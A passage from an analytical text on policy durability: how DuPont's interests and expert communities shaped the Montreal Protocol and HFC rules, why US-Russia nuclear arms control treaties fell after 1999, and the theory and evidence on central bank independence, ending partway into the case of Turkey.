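Early in March 1988, three senators asked DuPont to honor its promise to stop making CFCs if they proved harmful. Its chairman, Richard Heckert, refused, saying that the evidence did not yet justify large cuts. On March 15 the Ozone Trends Panel, an expert group that included the DuPont scientist Mack McFarland, reported that ozone was already declining over the northern hemisphere, where most of DuPont's customers lived. On March 24 the company announced that it would stop making CFCs.

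DuPont officials said they had simply followed the science, and one testified that nobody mentioned money during the week of the decision. Maxwell and Briscoe, who interviewed DuPont officials, think the company had in effect made its choice in 1986, partly for commercial reasons. The aerosol ban had left American producers with too much factory capacity, and CFC prices had not risen in real terms for more than ten years. DuPont had shelved several substitutes because nobody would pay more for them while CFCs were on sale, so only a worldwide rule could create a market for them.

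DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price of the main CFCs. If a $500 refrigerator contains $2 worth of CFC, a substitute at ten times the price adds $18 to its cost, which few shoppers would notice. The chemical company would receive $20 per refrigerator instead of $2, so it would take in five times as much money even if it sold half the volume. Fewer than six large companies had the skill and capital to compete in this market. The appeal of regulation to these companies fits Stigler's view that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit.

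But profit alone does not explain why DuPont changed its position when it did. CFCs had been a poor business since the late 1970s, and DuPont had known about substitutes for about as long, yet it spent the early 1980s opposing rules that would have helped it sell those substitutes. By 1986 the ozone hole had alarmed the public, the EPA was discussing an 85 percent cut, and DuPont expected strict American rules that would not bind its European rivals. It therefore preferred an international treaty. The scientists and the public fear of the hole probably persuaded DuPont that regulation was coming, and the company then backed the version that suited it best.

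DuPont did not get everything it wanted. It would have preferred a transition of twenty to thirty years, but the rich countries stopped production within nine years. Congress taxed the windfall profits that scarcity created and restricted HCFCs, which DuPont had hoped would meet as much as 40 percent of future CFC demand. Electronics companies, among DuPont's most profitable customers, switched to water-based cleaning or redesigned their processes so that circuit boards needed no cleaning.

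Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, goes further than Maxwell and Briscoe by treating control over technology as a source of corporate power in its own right. He objects to the usual account, in which governments set a standard and companies then invent the technology to meet it. British policy fits his view well. ICI came to see commercial opportunities in CFC substitutes, and by 1990 the European Community was pressing for a complete end to CFCs.

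### A good bargain for the United States

Another explanation, from Sunstein, is that the protocol was an excellent deal for the United States, which pushed hardest for it. Early in 1987 Reagan's officials disagreed about cuts, with the budget office skeptical and the EPA in favor. A study by the President's Council of Economic Advisers helped settle the matter by finding that the value of preventing skin cancer deaths far exceeded any estimate of the cost. Sunstein compares the EPA's figures for Montreal with an influential later estimate for the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty that the United States never ratified.

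| | Benefit to the United States | Cost to the United States | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal, all countries comply | $3,575 billion | $21 billion | $3,554 billion |
| Montreal cuts by the United States alone | $1,373 billion | $21 billion | $1,352 billion |
| Kyoto, all members comply | $12 billion | $325 billion | –$313 billion |
| Kyoto cuts by the United States alone | about zero | $325 billion | –$325 billion |

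(The Montreal figures are in 1985 dollars and the Kyoto figures in 1990 dollars.)

On these numbers, it made sense for the United States to cut CFCs even if nobody else did. It still wanted a treaty because production elsewhere was growing. The EPA projected that the ozone layer would lose half its ozone by 2100 without controls, 49 percent if only the United States made cuts, and 1.2 percent under the protocol.

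This explains a good deal, including why the Senate approved the Montreal Protocol without a dissenting vote and in 1997 voted unanimously against a climate treaty that exempted developing countries. But the huge benefit in the first row rests on a forecast of more than five million American deaths from skin cancer by 2165. Officials could not have made that forecast without the chemistry that Molina and Rowland started, and the agency that calculated it employed some of the people Haas counts in the community. So Sunstein's account depends on Haas's experts having already told the government what its interests were.

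The figures also do little to explain why the British government resisted cuts until ICI changed its position, since Britons were about as exposed to skin cancer as Americans. Sunstein allows that European governments may have misjudged their own interests. Magraw (2008), an environmental lawyer, replied to him that cost-benefit analysis cannot meaningfully be applied to climate change, which would undermine the bottom half of the table. The top half is safer, since the Montreal benefits could be overstated a hundredfold and still exceed the cost.

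### What has kept the treaty going

Every country in the world has now joined the Montreal Protocol, and several features of its design help to explain why they have stayed.

Members may not trade the controlled chemicals with countries outside the treaty. DuPont had worried that production would move to countries that had not signed, but a company that moved its CFC plant to one of them to escape the limits would have lost its customers in every member country. As more countries joined, staying out became more expensive.

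Poorer countries needed another reason to join. India and China pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had used more than 90 percent of the CFCs. The protocol therefore let developing countries increase their use for ten years before cutting it. The fund agreed in London pays the extra cost of converting their factories and supports small ozone offices in their ministries. The officials in these offices do the routine work Haas had in mind when he wrote about experts taking government posts, with the advantage that their salaries do not depend entirely on their own finance ministers.

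The treaty also lets its members respond to new evidence. Panels of experts report to them at least every four years, most recently in NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), which several international bodies and US agencies sponsored. If the members decide to speed up cuts in a chemical the treaty already covers, the new schedule binds all of them without another ratification. A separate panel reports on substitutes, and many of its members work for the companies that make or use them. Parson thinks this panel was especially valuable because engineers from competing firms kept finding that the firms could give up the chemicals sooner than anyone had promised. This arrangement would worry Culpepper, who warns that business does well when its own managers serve as the experts. It worked partly because the firms wanted to sell different replacements.

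Finally, the treaty gained defenders through policy feedback. In 1991 DuPont urged the EPA to speed up the phase-out. In 1995 two Republican congressmen, Tom DeLay and John Doolittle, introduced bills to repeal or delay the American phase-out, but neither became law. By then chemical and refrigeration companies had spent heavily on switching to substitutes and had little reason to want cheap CFCs back on the market.

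The ozone layer is recovering slowly and unevenly. WMO (2026) reports that the 2025 Antarctic hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, with a maximum ozone shortfall more than a quarter below the 1990–2010 average. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest by area in 48 years of monitoring. CIRES's *NOAA, NASA rank 2026 ozone hole among 10 largest on record* (2026) attributes its size to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of cold winds around Antarctica. Government scientists said it would have been larger without the cuts in CFCs, and they still expect a full recovery later this century. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a WMO warning that the ability to track the recovery is disappearing. Companies that make CFC substitutes benefit from keeping CFCs off the market, but they have much less interest in funding monitoring,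 such as weather balloons at the South Pole.

### The fight over HFCs

Hydrofluorocarbons, or HFCs, contain no chlorine and do not harm ozone, so refrigerator and car companies adopted them widely in the 1990s. Some of them trap thousands of times as much heat as the same weight of carbon dioxide. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 brought them under the ozone treaty, including its fund and panels, even though they harm the climate rather than the ozone layer.

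Chemical companies again had newer products to sell, and the American ones supported cutting HFCs. In December 2020 Congress passed the American Innovation and Manufacturing (AIM) Act, which orders an 85 percent cut in HFCs by 2036, as part of a large spending bill that President Trump signed. In September 2022 the Senate approved the Kigali Amendment by 69 votes to 27, with 21 Republicans in favor. Supporters talked about jobs and exports at least as much as the climate, and they could point out that members must stop trading HFCs with countries outside the amendment from 2033. Few voters had heard of the amendment, so the vote also fits the "Secret Congress" theory that bills that get little publicity can win support from both parties.

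Trump's second administration has since loosened part of the system. Under a 2023 rule, new supermarket refrigeration systems would have had to use refrigerants that trap no more than 150 or 300 times as much heat as carbon dioxide, depending on the equipment. EPA's *Phasedown of Hydrofluorocarbons* (2026) describes a May 2026 rule that raises this limit to 1,400 times until 2032. The rule also lets contractors install older air conditioners until supplies run out. The agency expects the rule to save $976 million by 2050, an average of about $40 million a year.

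Supermarket executives joined Trump for the announcement, but other businesses objected. Chemnick (2026), in *EPA's HFC delay tests Trump's made in America agenda*, reports a backlash from American manufacturers. In June HARDI (2026), which represents distributors of heating and cooling equipment, and two contractors' associations sued over parts of the rule. Slone (2026), in *HVACR Trade Groups Challenge EPA Refrigerant Rule in Federal Court*, quotes HARDI calling the departure from the original deadlines "legally flawed, economically reckless." Eighteen Democratic-led states, along with Washington, D.C., and New York City, sued in July, according to SEJ's *States, NYC Sue EPA For Relaxing Climate Rule Over Hydrofluorocarbons* (2026). McKenna (2026), in *The Trump Administration Praised a Georgia Manufacturer*, reports that Alta Refrigeration is suing because it thinks the EPA did not go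 far enough.

The courts have not settled these cases, so it is too early to say whether the companies that invested in substitutes can protect the deadlines as well as they protected the CFC ban. The cut in total HFC supply is more secure because Congress wrote it into law. EPA (2026) accepts that it must carry out the act "unless and until Congress amends federal law", and in June the Supreme Court left in place a ruling that upheld how the agency does this (Kurt, 2026, *SCOTUS Declines to Hear Refrigerant Case Seeking to Curb EPA Power*). If supermarkets keep buying equipment that needs the older refrigerants while the legal supply shrinks, their price will probably rise, and the supermarkets may then ask Congress to change the act.

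## Why the arms control treaties fell after the Cold War

The ozone treaty gave chemical companies a reason to defend it, but the nuclear treaties gave weapons manufacturers no such reason. The nuclear treaties' main defenders were officials, scholars and campaigners. Between 1999 and 2026 the United States rejected, left or let lapse almost every treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear forces. Congress voted on the first two losses, both in 1999, and on none of the later ones.

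### Two losses in 1999

President Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which bans all nuclear explosions, in 1996. The Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty, so 34 opponents can stop one. Jesse Helms, the Republican who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, ignored the CTBT for two years. When Democrats demanded a vote, Republican leaders scheduled one for less than two weeks later. Senator Jon Kyl had already been recruiting opponents, and six former defense secretaries wrote to oppose the treaty. Sixty-two senators asked for a delay once defeat looked certain, but a few conservatives blocked the delay. On October 13, 1999, the treaty got 48 votes, 19 short of the 67 it needed.

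Senator Jesse Helms wanted to abolish the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Clinton agreed to merge it into the State Department in April 1997, days before the Senate approved a treaty banning chemical weapons, probably partly to win that vote. The agency closed in April 1999. Peter Haas expected experts in government posts to stay until a crisis discredited their advice, but the agency lost its independence without such a crisis.

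### Leaving by letter

A president needs 67 Senate votes to join a treaty if every senator votes, but can withdraw from one by sending a letter. On December 13, 2001, President George W. Bush gave Russia six months' notice that he was ending the ABM Treaty. He wanted a missile defense against small attacks from countries such as North Korea. The treaty required him only to state which "extraordinary events" had jeopardized the country's supreme interests, and nobody had the power to overrule him.

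Senate Democrats had drafted limits on missile defense tests that would violate the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, but they dropped the limits after the attacks of September 11. Thirty-two members of the House sued Bush over his withdrawal from the treaty, and a federal judge ruled that they lacked standing. The Supreme Court had also declined to stop President Carter from ending a defense treaty with Taiwan in 1979.

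| Treaty | Senate vote to join | How the United States left | Had Russia broken it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | 88–2 in 1972 | Bush gave notice in December 2001 | Bush did not claim so |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | 93–5 in 1988 | Trump gave notice in February 2019 | Yes, with a banned missile |
| Open Skies Treaty | Approved in 1993 | Trump gave notice in May 2020 | Partly, by restricting some flights |
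| New START | 71–26 in 2010 | It expired in February 2026 | Yes, by suspending inspections and data exchanges |

Russia responded to the ABM withdrawal by dropping START II, a 1993 treaty that would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads. Arms controllers especially feared these missiles because they give both sides a strong reason to fire first. If one missile carries ten warheads, an enemy can destroy all ten by hitting a single silo.

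The arms race that the experts' theory predicted was slow to start. Bush and Vladimir Putin agreed in 2002 to cut deployed warheads further, and the United States has built 44 long-range interceptors, fewer than the 100 that the ABM Treaty allowed at a single site. But in 2018 Putin announced new weapons designed to get past American defenses and blamed them on the American withdrawal from the treaty. In January 2025 Trump ordered work on a much larger missile shield.

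The INF Treaty banned American and Russian ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. The United States first publicly accused Russia of breaking it in 2014, and NATO governments agreed by the time Trump gave notice of withdrawal. The Open Skies Treaty let its members fly unarmed planes over one another's territory to photograph military sites. European allies asked Trump to stay in it. Congress had passed a law requiring 120 days' warning before any notice of withdrawal, but the administration ignored it, arguing that Congress could not restrict the president's power in this way.

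Returning to a treaty is much harder than leaving it. After the United States left the Open Skies Treaty, the Air Force retired its two planes for treaty flights, and in 2021 President Biden decided not to rejoin. Even a little-noticed law is hard to repeal because the repeal must pass both houses of Congress, but presidents have left treaties without a vote in Congress. In 2023 Congress tried to change this for one treaty, barring presidents from leaving NATO without a new law or the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. No court has tested the restriction.

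### The last treaty expires

New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each, was set to expire without either country having to end it. It ran for ten years and allowed one extension of up to five, which Biden and Putin used in 2021. Putin suspended Russian participation in 2023, during the war in Ukraine, but said Russia would respect the limits. In September 2025 he offered to keep them for another year after the treaty expired.

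On February 5, 2026, the day New START lapsed, Ploughshares' *The New START treaty expired* (2026) relayed reports that the US and Russian governments were discussing keeping to the old limits for six more months. Two days later, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026), by the nuclear policy analysts Lewis and Stein, described this as a reported handshake deal. No firm agreement seems to have followed. *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), an editorial from the Arms Control Association, which campaigns for such treaties, reports that Trump turned down Putin's offer and that Secretary of State Marco Rubio called for a "new era" of arms control that includes China.

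Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that their statement contained no steps toward limits. No treaty is under negotiation still.

### Russian violations and Chinese growth

The simplest explanation is that the treaties stopped serving American interests because Russia cheated and China grew stronger. This explanation fits the INF Treaty best. Russia had deployed a missile that the treaty banned, while China, which had never joined, was free to build hundreds of the same kind.

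Russian violations and China's growing arsenal do not explain the earlier losses well. Bush did not accuse Russia of breaking the ABM Treaty when he announced the US withdrawal in 2001, and China then had only about twenty missiles that could reach the continental United States. Russia also ratified the test ban in 2000, the year after the US Senate rejected it.

China matters much more to the end of New START. Kroenig and Marine (2026), in *Washington should pursue trilateral arms control*, cite a projection that China will have 1,500 warheads by 2035 and argue that treaties between two countries are no longer adequate. If the United States and Russia each kept 1,550 deployed warheads, the United States would face about 3,050 Russian and Chinese warheads.

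Experts disagree about whether the growth of China's arsenal makes a limit of 1,550 warheads unsafe. A planner who wants to be able to destroy enemy missiles before they launch needs more warheads, because China has dug hundreds of new silos. Someone who thinks like the arms controllers of 1960 would ask how many American warheads would survive an attack by both Russia and China. American submarines at sea carry hundreds of warheads that neither country can reliably find, so 1,550 might still be enough.

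A three-way bargain would also be much harder to reach. China has argued that its arsenal is too small for it to join three-way cuts. Trump said before the Shenzhen meeting that the Chinese would stop building only if he gave up 2,000 weapons. Krepon counted four pairs of nuclear-armed competitors, an unprecedented number, in *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet*, a post on the Arms Control Wonk blog. India watches China and Pakistan watches India, so a limit that suits Washington and Beijing could still alarm others.

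None of this explains why Trump refused an offer to keep the existing limits for a year while officials talked. Russia had stopped allowing inspections, so the United States could not have checked compliance as closely as before. But it can count silos and submarines by satellite, and it could have started adding warheads to its missiles as soon as it saw a large Russian increase.

### Experts on the other side

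The arms controllers also had expert opponents. In 1969 Albert Wohlstetter, who had helped start the field, recruited two graduate students, Richard Perle and Paul Wolfowitz, for the campaign for missile defense. In the 1970s Perle advised Senator Henry Jackson, a leading critic of the treaties with Moscow. In 1976 other critics founded the Committee on the Present Danger, and Reagan later gave dozens of its members government posts.

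The same pattern recurred under George W. Bush. In 1998 a commission created by Congress and chaired by Donald Rumsfeld, with Wolfowitz as a member, warned that North Korea or Iran could build a missile able to reach the United States within about five years of deciding to. Six weeks later North Korea fired a three-stage rocket over Japan, which made the warning look prescient. In 2001 Rumsfeld became defense secretary and Wolfowitz his deputy. John Bolton, another critic of the treaties, took charge of arms control at the State Department.

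This group meets most of Haas's conditions about as well as the arms controllers did. Its members valued American freedom of action and worked toward a common policy. They believed that democracies keep treaties while dictatorships cheat, and that stronger forces and missile defenses prevent war better than agreed limits do. Like the arms controllers, they had no way to test their ideas about nuclear war. Both groups used a frightening event to get officials' attention and then took jobs in government. Haas's theory therefore explains the fall of the treaties nearly as well as their rise, which makes it hard to use the theory to predict which policies will last.

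The order of events helps show how much these critics mattered. In 2011, Bolton called in The Wall Street Journal for the United States to leave the INF Treaty unless other countries joined it. The Obama administration publicly accused Russia of cheating in 2014 but stayed in the treaty. Trump announced the withdrawal in October 2018, six months after Bolton became his national security adviser. So Russian cheating did not by itself lead to withdrawal. The comparison is imperfect, because Russia had started deploying the missile in the meantime and Trump himself disliked agreements he had not negotiated.

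Some of the critics support treaties. Matthew Kroenig has argued for years that a stronger nuclear force gives the United States an advantage, yet he and Marine want limits that cover all three powers.

### A shrinking profession

The arms controllers' field was also losing funding. In 2021 the MacArthur Foundation, an American philanthropy, announced that it would stop funding nuclear work after about forty years. *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, 2022) put private giving on nuclear issues at about $47 million a year, of which MacArthur had provided about $15 million, and US government spending on nuclear weapons at $63.4 billion a year. Toma predicted a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain".

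The MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) drew on interviews with 68 people and concluded that the same people had led the field for decades and that newcomers struggled to establish themselves. A few grantees said that women and people of color who had recently entered the field were the first to leave, because of poor funding and working conditions.

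New donors have replaced part of the money. Carnegie Corporation of New York (2025) announced a group of funders with up to $10.2 million in initial funding. According to Longview's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund*, the group's first round attracted nearly 500 applications and awarded $5.4 million, about 8% of what promising proposals had requested.

The government has lost expertise too. Hinderstein's *Cutting Nuclear Nonproliferation Funding Will Undermine U.S. National Security* (2025) criticized Congress for moving $185 million out of a program at the agency that runs the American weapons laboratories and much of the work against nuclear proliferation. The Arms Control Association's *The Vanishing Infrastructure of Arms Control* (2026) lists trained personnel, routines and professional relationships among the losses.

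The dates make it hard to blame these cuts for the lost treaties. MacArthur gave the field roughly $100 million between 2015 and 2020, yet the United States left the INF and Open Skies treaties in those years. Donors and students may instead have drifted away partly because the field kept losing. The cuts probably matter more for future treaties, because a president who wanted to replace New START would now have fewer experts to send. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said in September 2026 that replacing it would take "very lengthy, meticulous, and expert-level negotiations" (DeCamp 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

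### A public that had stopped watching

No crowd close to the size of the 1982 freeze rally in New York gathered to support the ABM Treaty in 2001 or New START in 2026. The MacArthur evaluation found that the field "has not engaged the public in building political power behind their policy objectives".

In 1999, polls found that roughly four in five Americans still favored a test ban, but few would have changed their vote over it, so a senator could oppose the treaty at little political risk.

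The ratification of New START in 2010 shows that experts could secure a treaty without a mass movement, but had to make concessions to do so. President Obama had the support of former secretaries of state and military commanders from both parties, but he still needed Republican votes. To get them, his administration promised about $85 billion over ten years for the weapons laboratories and factories. Senator Kyl, who had pressed for the money, voted against the treaty anyway. The treaty has now expired, while the modernization of American nuclear weapons has continued and grown. Laboratories, contractors and the members of Congress who represent them had a reason to keep the spending, and no comparable group gained from a ceiling of 1,550 warheads. Patashnik and Pierson describe this kind of policy feedback, but here the constituency formed around the concession rather than the treaty.

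However, more public attention might not have helped in every case. Missile defense is easy to like, and in the months after September 11 it would have been hard to campaign for leaving the country undefended against missiles.

### What is still standing

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 has survived with about 190 members, although its last three review conferences failed. A member can leave on three months' notice, less than the ABM Treaty required, yet only North Korea has ever announced its withdrawal. The exit rules therefore can't explain why the NPT lasted. Its members extended it indefinitely in 1995, so it has no expiry date. It also benefits the strongest states by letting five countries keep nuclear weapons while forbidding the other members to build them. Most of them benefit too, because their neighbors have made the same promise. The treaties that fell restricted the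 United States and Russia themselves, which fits the realist view that strong states keep the rules that suit them.

The pause in nuclear testing is a harder case for the realists, because it does restrict the great powers. The United States has not conducted a nuclear explosion since Congress imposed a moratorium in 1992, even though the law allowed testing to resume if another country tested after September 1996, as India and Pakistan did in 1998. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has 188 signatories but is not in force, because nine countries whose ratification it needs, including the United States, China and Russia, have not ratified it.

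Several groups have reasons to support the pause in nuclear testing. The weapons laboratories receive billions of dollars for supercomputers and lasers that let them check old warheads without exploding any. The United States carried out more than half of the world's 2,000 or so nuclear tests, so it has the most data. Experts quoted in *Experts* (Losey, 2025) expect other countries to follow an American test and use the chance to catch up. People who lived downwind of the Nevada test site, and the politicians who represent them, have objected whenever officials have raised the idea of resuming tests.

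Ending the pause in testing also takes more work than ending a treaty. Workers would have to prepare a shaft and instruments in Nevada, which the Energy Department has said could take two to three years for a full test, and Congress would have to keep paying for it. In October 2025 Trump ordered tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) describes the confusion that followed, as some people thought he meant explosions and others missiles. His energy secretary then said that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions.

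The pause in nuclear testing has become less secure. In 2026 the Trump administration accused China of setting off a 10-ton nuclear explosion in June 2020, less than a thousandth as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. According to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026), the US mission to the United Nations said in October that the norm against testing was "an illusion created by an unverifiable treaty". The official who presented the American case holds the State Department's senior arms control post, the kind of job in which arms controllers once defended their own ideas.

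The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) replies that the monitoring data on the alleged Chinese test are inconclusive, but concedes that existing sensors could miss very small explosions. If the treaty were in force, inspectors could visit a suspected site at short notice, but entry into force would require the approval that the Senate refused in 1999.

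## Central bank independence and the pressure to end it

An American president can leave a nuclear treaty by sending a letter, but he cannot order the central bank to lower interest rates. In most countries the law now protects the central bank's decisions on short-term rates from elected politicians, an arrangement called central bank independence. Economists and central bankers argued for it, but few voters asked for it. Politicians have strong reasons to dislike it, because cheap borrowing before an election is popular. Since 2019 the presidents of Turkey and the United States have both tried to remove central bankers who kept rates higher than they wanted.

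### Why a government might give up control of interest rates

In the 1970s inflation was high in most rich countries, and many central banks did too little to stop it. *Central bank independence*, a Bundesbank speech honoring the German economist Otmar Issing, gives the usual explanation, that central banks were too vulnerable to political pressure. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott made a more exact argument in 1977, when they showed that a government free to choose the best policy at each moment can do worse than one bound by a rule. In 1983 Robert Barro and David Gordon developed the argument as it applies to inflation.

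Suppose a government wants to keep this loss as small as possible:

½π² + ½λ(y − ȳ − k)²

Here π is inflation, y is output and ȳ is the economy's normal output. The government wants output k percent above normal, perhaps because an election is near. The number λ (lambda) is the weight it puts on output compared with inflation. Because the misses are squared, a large miss counts much more than a small one.

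Output rises above normal only when inflation surprises people:

y = ȳ + b(π − πᵉ)

The term πᵉ is the inflation people expect. If workers sign wage contracts expecting stable prices and prices then rise by 2 percent, their labor becomes cheaper than anyone planned, so companies hire more workers. The term b is the extra output produced by each percentage point of unexpected inflation.

The government picks inflation after people have signed their contracts. Putting the second equation into the first and finding the lowest loss gives its best choice:

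π = (λb²πᵉ + λbk) / (1 + λb²)

With b = 1, k = 4 and λ = 0.5, the government would choose as follows.

| Inflation people expect | Inflation the government then chooses | Output compared with normal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 1.33 percent | 1.33 percent above |
| 1 percent | 1.67 percent | 0.67 percent above |
| 2 percent | 2 percent | Normal |
| 3 percent | 2.33 percent | 0.67 percent below |

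If the government promises zero inflation and everyone believes it, its best move is to break the promise. People can work this out, so they don't believe the promise. The only expectation the government will not prove wrong is 2 percent. Setting inflation π equal to expected inflation πᵉ gives λbk, which here is 0.5 × 1 × 4 = 2, and output stays at its normal level. The government's loss is 6, compared with 4 if it could bind itself to zero inflation.

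In 1985 Kenneth Rogoff proposed solving this problem by having the government hand the decision to a banker who cares less about output than it does. If the banker's λ is 0.1, inflation is 0.4 percent and output is still normal. Even by the government's own standards, the loss falls from 6 to 4.08.

The banker handles unexpected economic shocks worse than the government does. If an oil crisis cut output by 3 percent after people had signed their contracts, the government would let inflation rise to 3 percent, and output would be 2 percent below normal. The banker would hold inflation to about 0.7 percent, and output would be about 2.7 percent below normal. Rogoff therefore wanted a banker who cared less about output than the public does but did not ignore it.

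Alan Blinder, a vice chairman of the Federal Reserve (the US central bank, or Fed) in the 1990s, later wrote that he had never felt the temptation the model describes. If central bankers don't try to push output above normal, k is zero and so is the extra inflation. This is a good objection to the model as an account of central bankers, but it is weaker when the model is applied to presidents, who may want a boom even when the bankers do not.

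Bennett McCallum argued in 1995 that delegation only moves the temptation to break promises. A government that would break its promise about inflation would also be tempted to break its promise to leave the central banker alone. Rogoff's solution therefore works only if firing the banker is difficult.

### How independence spread

Before 1989 only a few countries, including West Germany, Switzerland and the United States, had strongly independent central banks. That year New Zealand passed a law making its central bank responsible for stable prices. The Maastricht Treaty of 1992 required every country that adopted the euro to make its central bank independent. In May 1997 a new British government gave the Bank of England control over interest rates within days of taking office. Japan's reform took effect in 1998, and most of the formerly communist countries of Europe changed their laws during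 the 1990s.

Juliet Johnson's *Priests of Prosperity* (2016) is the best account of the experts' part in the spread of central bank independence. Central bankers from rich countries, together with the International Monetary Fund, trained officials from formerly communist countries, sent them advisers and helped draft their laws. These experts agreed that central banks should aim for stable prices and be independent of politicians. They shared a theory, methods of judging evidence and a policy aim, so they fit Peter Haas's definition of an epistemic community better than most groups that scholars have called one.

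Johnson also found that many of the new central banks had closer ties to foreign colleagues than to anyone at home. After the 2008 financial crisis, politicians who wanted more control met little domestic resistance. In Hungary, for example, Prime Minister Viktor Orbán put his own economy minister in charge of the central bank in 2013.

Kathleen McNamara, in *Rational Fictions* (2002), doubted that governments adopted independence because economists had shown that it worked. She thought they copied it because it had come to be seen as what modern, trustworthy states do. Simone Polillo and Mauro Guillén (2005) tested a similar idea on 71 countries in the 1990s. Countries were more likely to make their central banks independent if they depended more on foreign trade, investment and IMF-style lending, or if others in their trade networks had done so.

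These accounts can be combined. Pressure from lenders and competitors can explain why a government reformed its central bank in a particular year, and Johnson shows who supplied the draft law. The most powerful governments also mattered. Germany would give up its currency only for a European central bank much like its own, and the committee under Jacques Delors that designed the bank consisted mostly of central bank governors.

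In the 1990s, Adam Posen argued that where banks are politically strong and united against inflation, they get both an independent central bank and low inflation, so the law granting independence does little itself to lower inflation. Banks have reason to oppose inflation because lenders lose when it is higher than they expected. A bank that lends $100 for a year at 5 percent and expects 2 percent inflation counts on a real gain of about $3. If inflation turns out to be 8 percent, it loses about $3 instead. In Posen's data, independence explained very little once he accounted for the financial sector's opposition to inflation. He had to infer that opposition from indirect signs, such as whether banks could also deal in securities, so the result depends heavily on whether those signs measure political strength.

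Posen's argument fits both George Stigler's view that rules serve the industries they affect and the view that reforms need a constituency. A central bank supported by banks has a small, rich and attentive group of defenders, but those banks often want something different from the central bank when it regulates them.

### Does independence lower inflation?

Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers published the most famous evidence for central bank independence in 1993. They scored sixteen rich countries by the legal independence of their central banks and compared the scores with economic results from 1955 to 1988. Inflation averaged about 3 percent in Germany and Switzerland, which had the highest scores, and about 8 percent in Spain and New Zealand, which had the lowest. Independence had no visible relation to growth or unemployment, as the model predicts.

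A sample of sixteen countries is too small to establish that central bank independence lowers inflation. Germans remembered the hyperinflation of 1923, and a public that hates inflation may produce both an independent central bank and politicians who avoid inflationary policies. The bankers' opposition to inflation that Posen describes could also produce both. Inflation fell during the 1990s even in countries that had barely changed their central bank laws, so comparing inflation before and after a reform overstates the effect of independence.

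Newer studies follow many more countries as their laws change. Cyprus Mail's *ECB warns central bank independence key to price stability* (2026) describes European Central Bank (ECB) research on reforms in 155 countries over fifty years. The research found that independence helps keep prices stable by making monetary policy more credible, and that independent banks in democracies may not need to raise interest rates as sharply. The ECB has an obvious interest in this finding, but a sample this large is much better evidence than the original sixteen countries.

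Legal reforms have mostly continued to increase central bank independence. According to IMFS (2026), a survey by Sylvester Eijffinger and Jakob de Haan cites a count of 35 reforms after 2016 that increased it and 7 that reduced it. However, governments can also get what they want from central banks without changing the law.

Binder (2024), in *De Facto and De Jure Central Bank Independence*, measured what governments do in practice. Using country reports from two business information firms, she recorded whether the reports mentioned political pressure on each of 118 central banks in every quarter since 2010, and whether the bank gave in. About 39 percent of the banks had faced pressure at least once by 2019. In a typical quarter 6 percent of banks faced pressure, but the share reached 14 percent in the first quarter of 2019, the highest in her data. In an earlier summary, Binder's *Political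 Pressure on Central Banks*, more than 90 percent of the cases involved pressure for easier policy, which usually means lower interest rates.

Governments pressured central banks with strong legal protection about as often as those with weaker protection. Binder found that pressure was more common under nationalist leaders and less common in countries with strong checks and balances. Inflation tended to rise after pressure even when the bank reportedly resisted. She suggests that people expect the bank to give in eventually, and that this expectation alone can push prices up.

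Binder's method has limits. A government that spends too much may cause inflation and also press the central bank for cheap money, in which case the pressure is partly a symptom of the overspending. Analysts may also be quicker to report pressure when inflation is already in the news.

*Political Pressure on the Fed* (Drechsel, 2026) tries to isolate the effects of that pressure. From presidents' daily schedules between 1933 and 2016, Drechsel collected more than 800 meetings and calls with Fed officials, including 160 for Richard Nixon and 6 for Bill Clinton. Most contact is innocent, since a president may want advice in a recession. Drechsel therefore built his analysis around late 1971, when Nixon wanted lower interest rates before the 1972 election and spoke with the Fed's chairman, Arthur Burns, 17 times in each of two successive quarters.

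He uses a statistical model to identify shocks that resemble that episode, in which contact rises, interest rates fall and prices go up. He estimates that half as much pressure as Nixon applied, kept up for six months, raises the price level by about 7 percent over the next decade. He finds little sign of gains in output or employment.

Barro and Gordon's theory predicts this result, but Drechsel's method assumes that pressure raises prices, so the size and persistence of the effect are more informative than its direction. The estimate also relies heavily on one unusual year, 1971. Nixon ended the dollar's link to gold that August, which could have raised prices regardless of what Burns did. To check this, Drechsel looked for a general 1971 inflation shock without using the data on meetings, and found only a short-lived effect on prices. His results were similar when he added Lyndon Johnson's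 pressure on the Fed in the 1960s.

### Turkey: three governors in two years

Turkey made its central bank independent in 2001, during a financial crisis in which it needed IMF loans. The bank scored about 0.9 out of 1 on the political scientist Ana Carolina Garriga's index of legal independence, near the top tenth of the world, but the reports Binder read mentioned political pressure on it in 60 percent of quarters.

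In 2018 a decree ended the fixed five-year term of Turkey's central bank governor, and President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan could then replace governors by himself. He believes that high interest rates cause inflation, the opposite of what most economists think.

| Date | What happened | Official annual inflation |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Erdoğan dismissed Murat Çetinkaya, who had kept the main rate at 24 percent | 17 percent |
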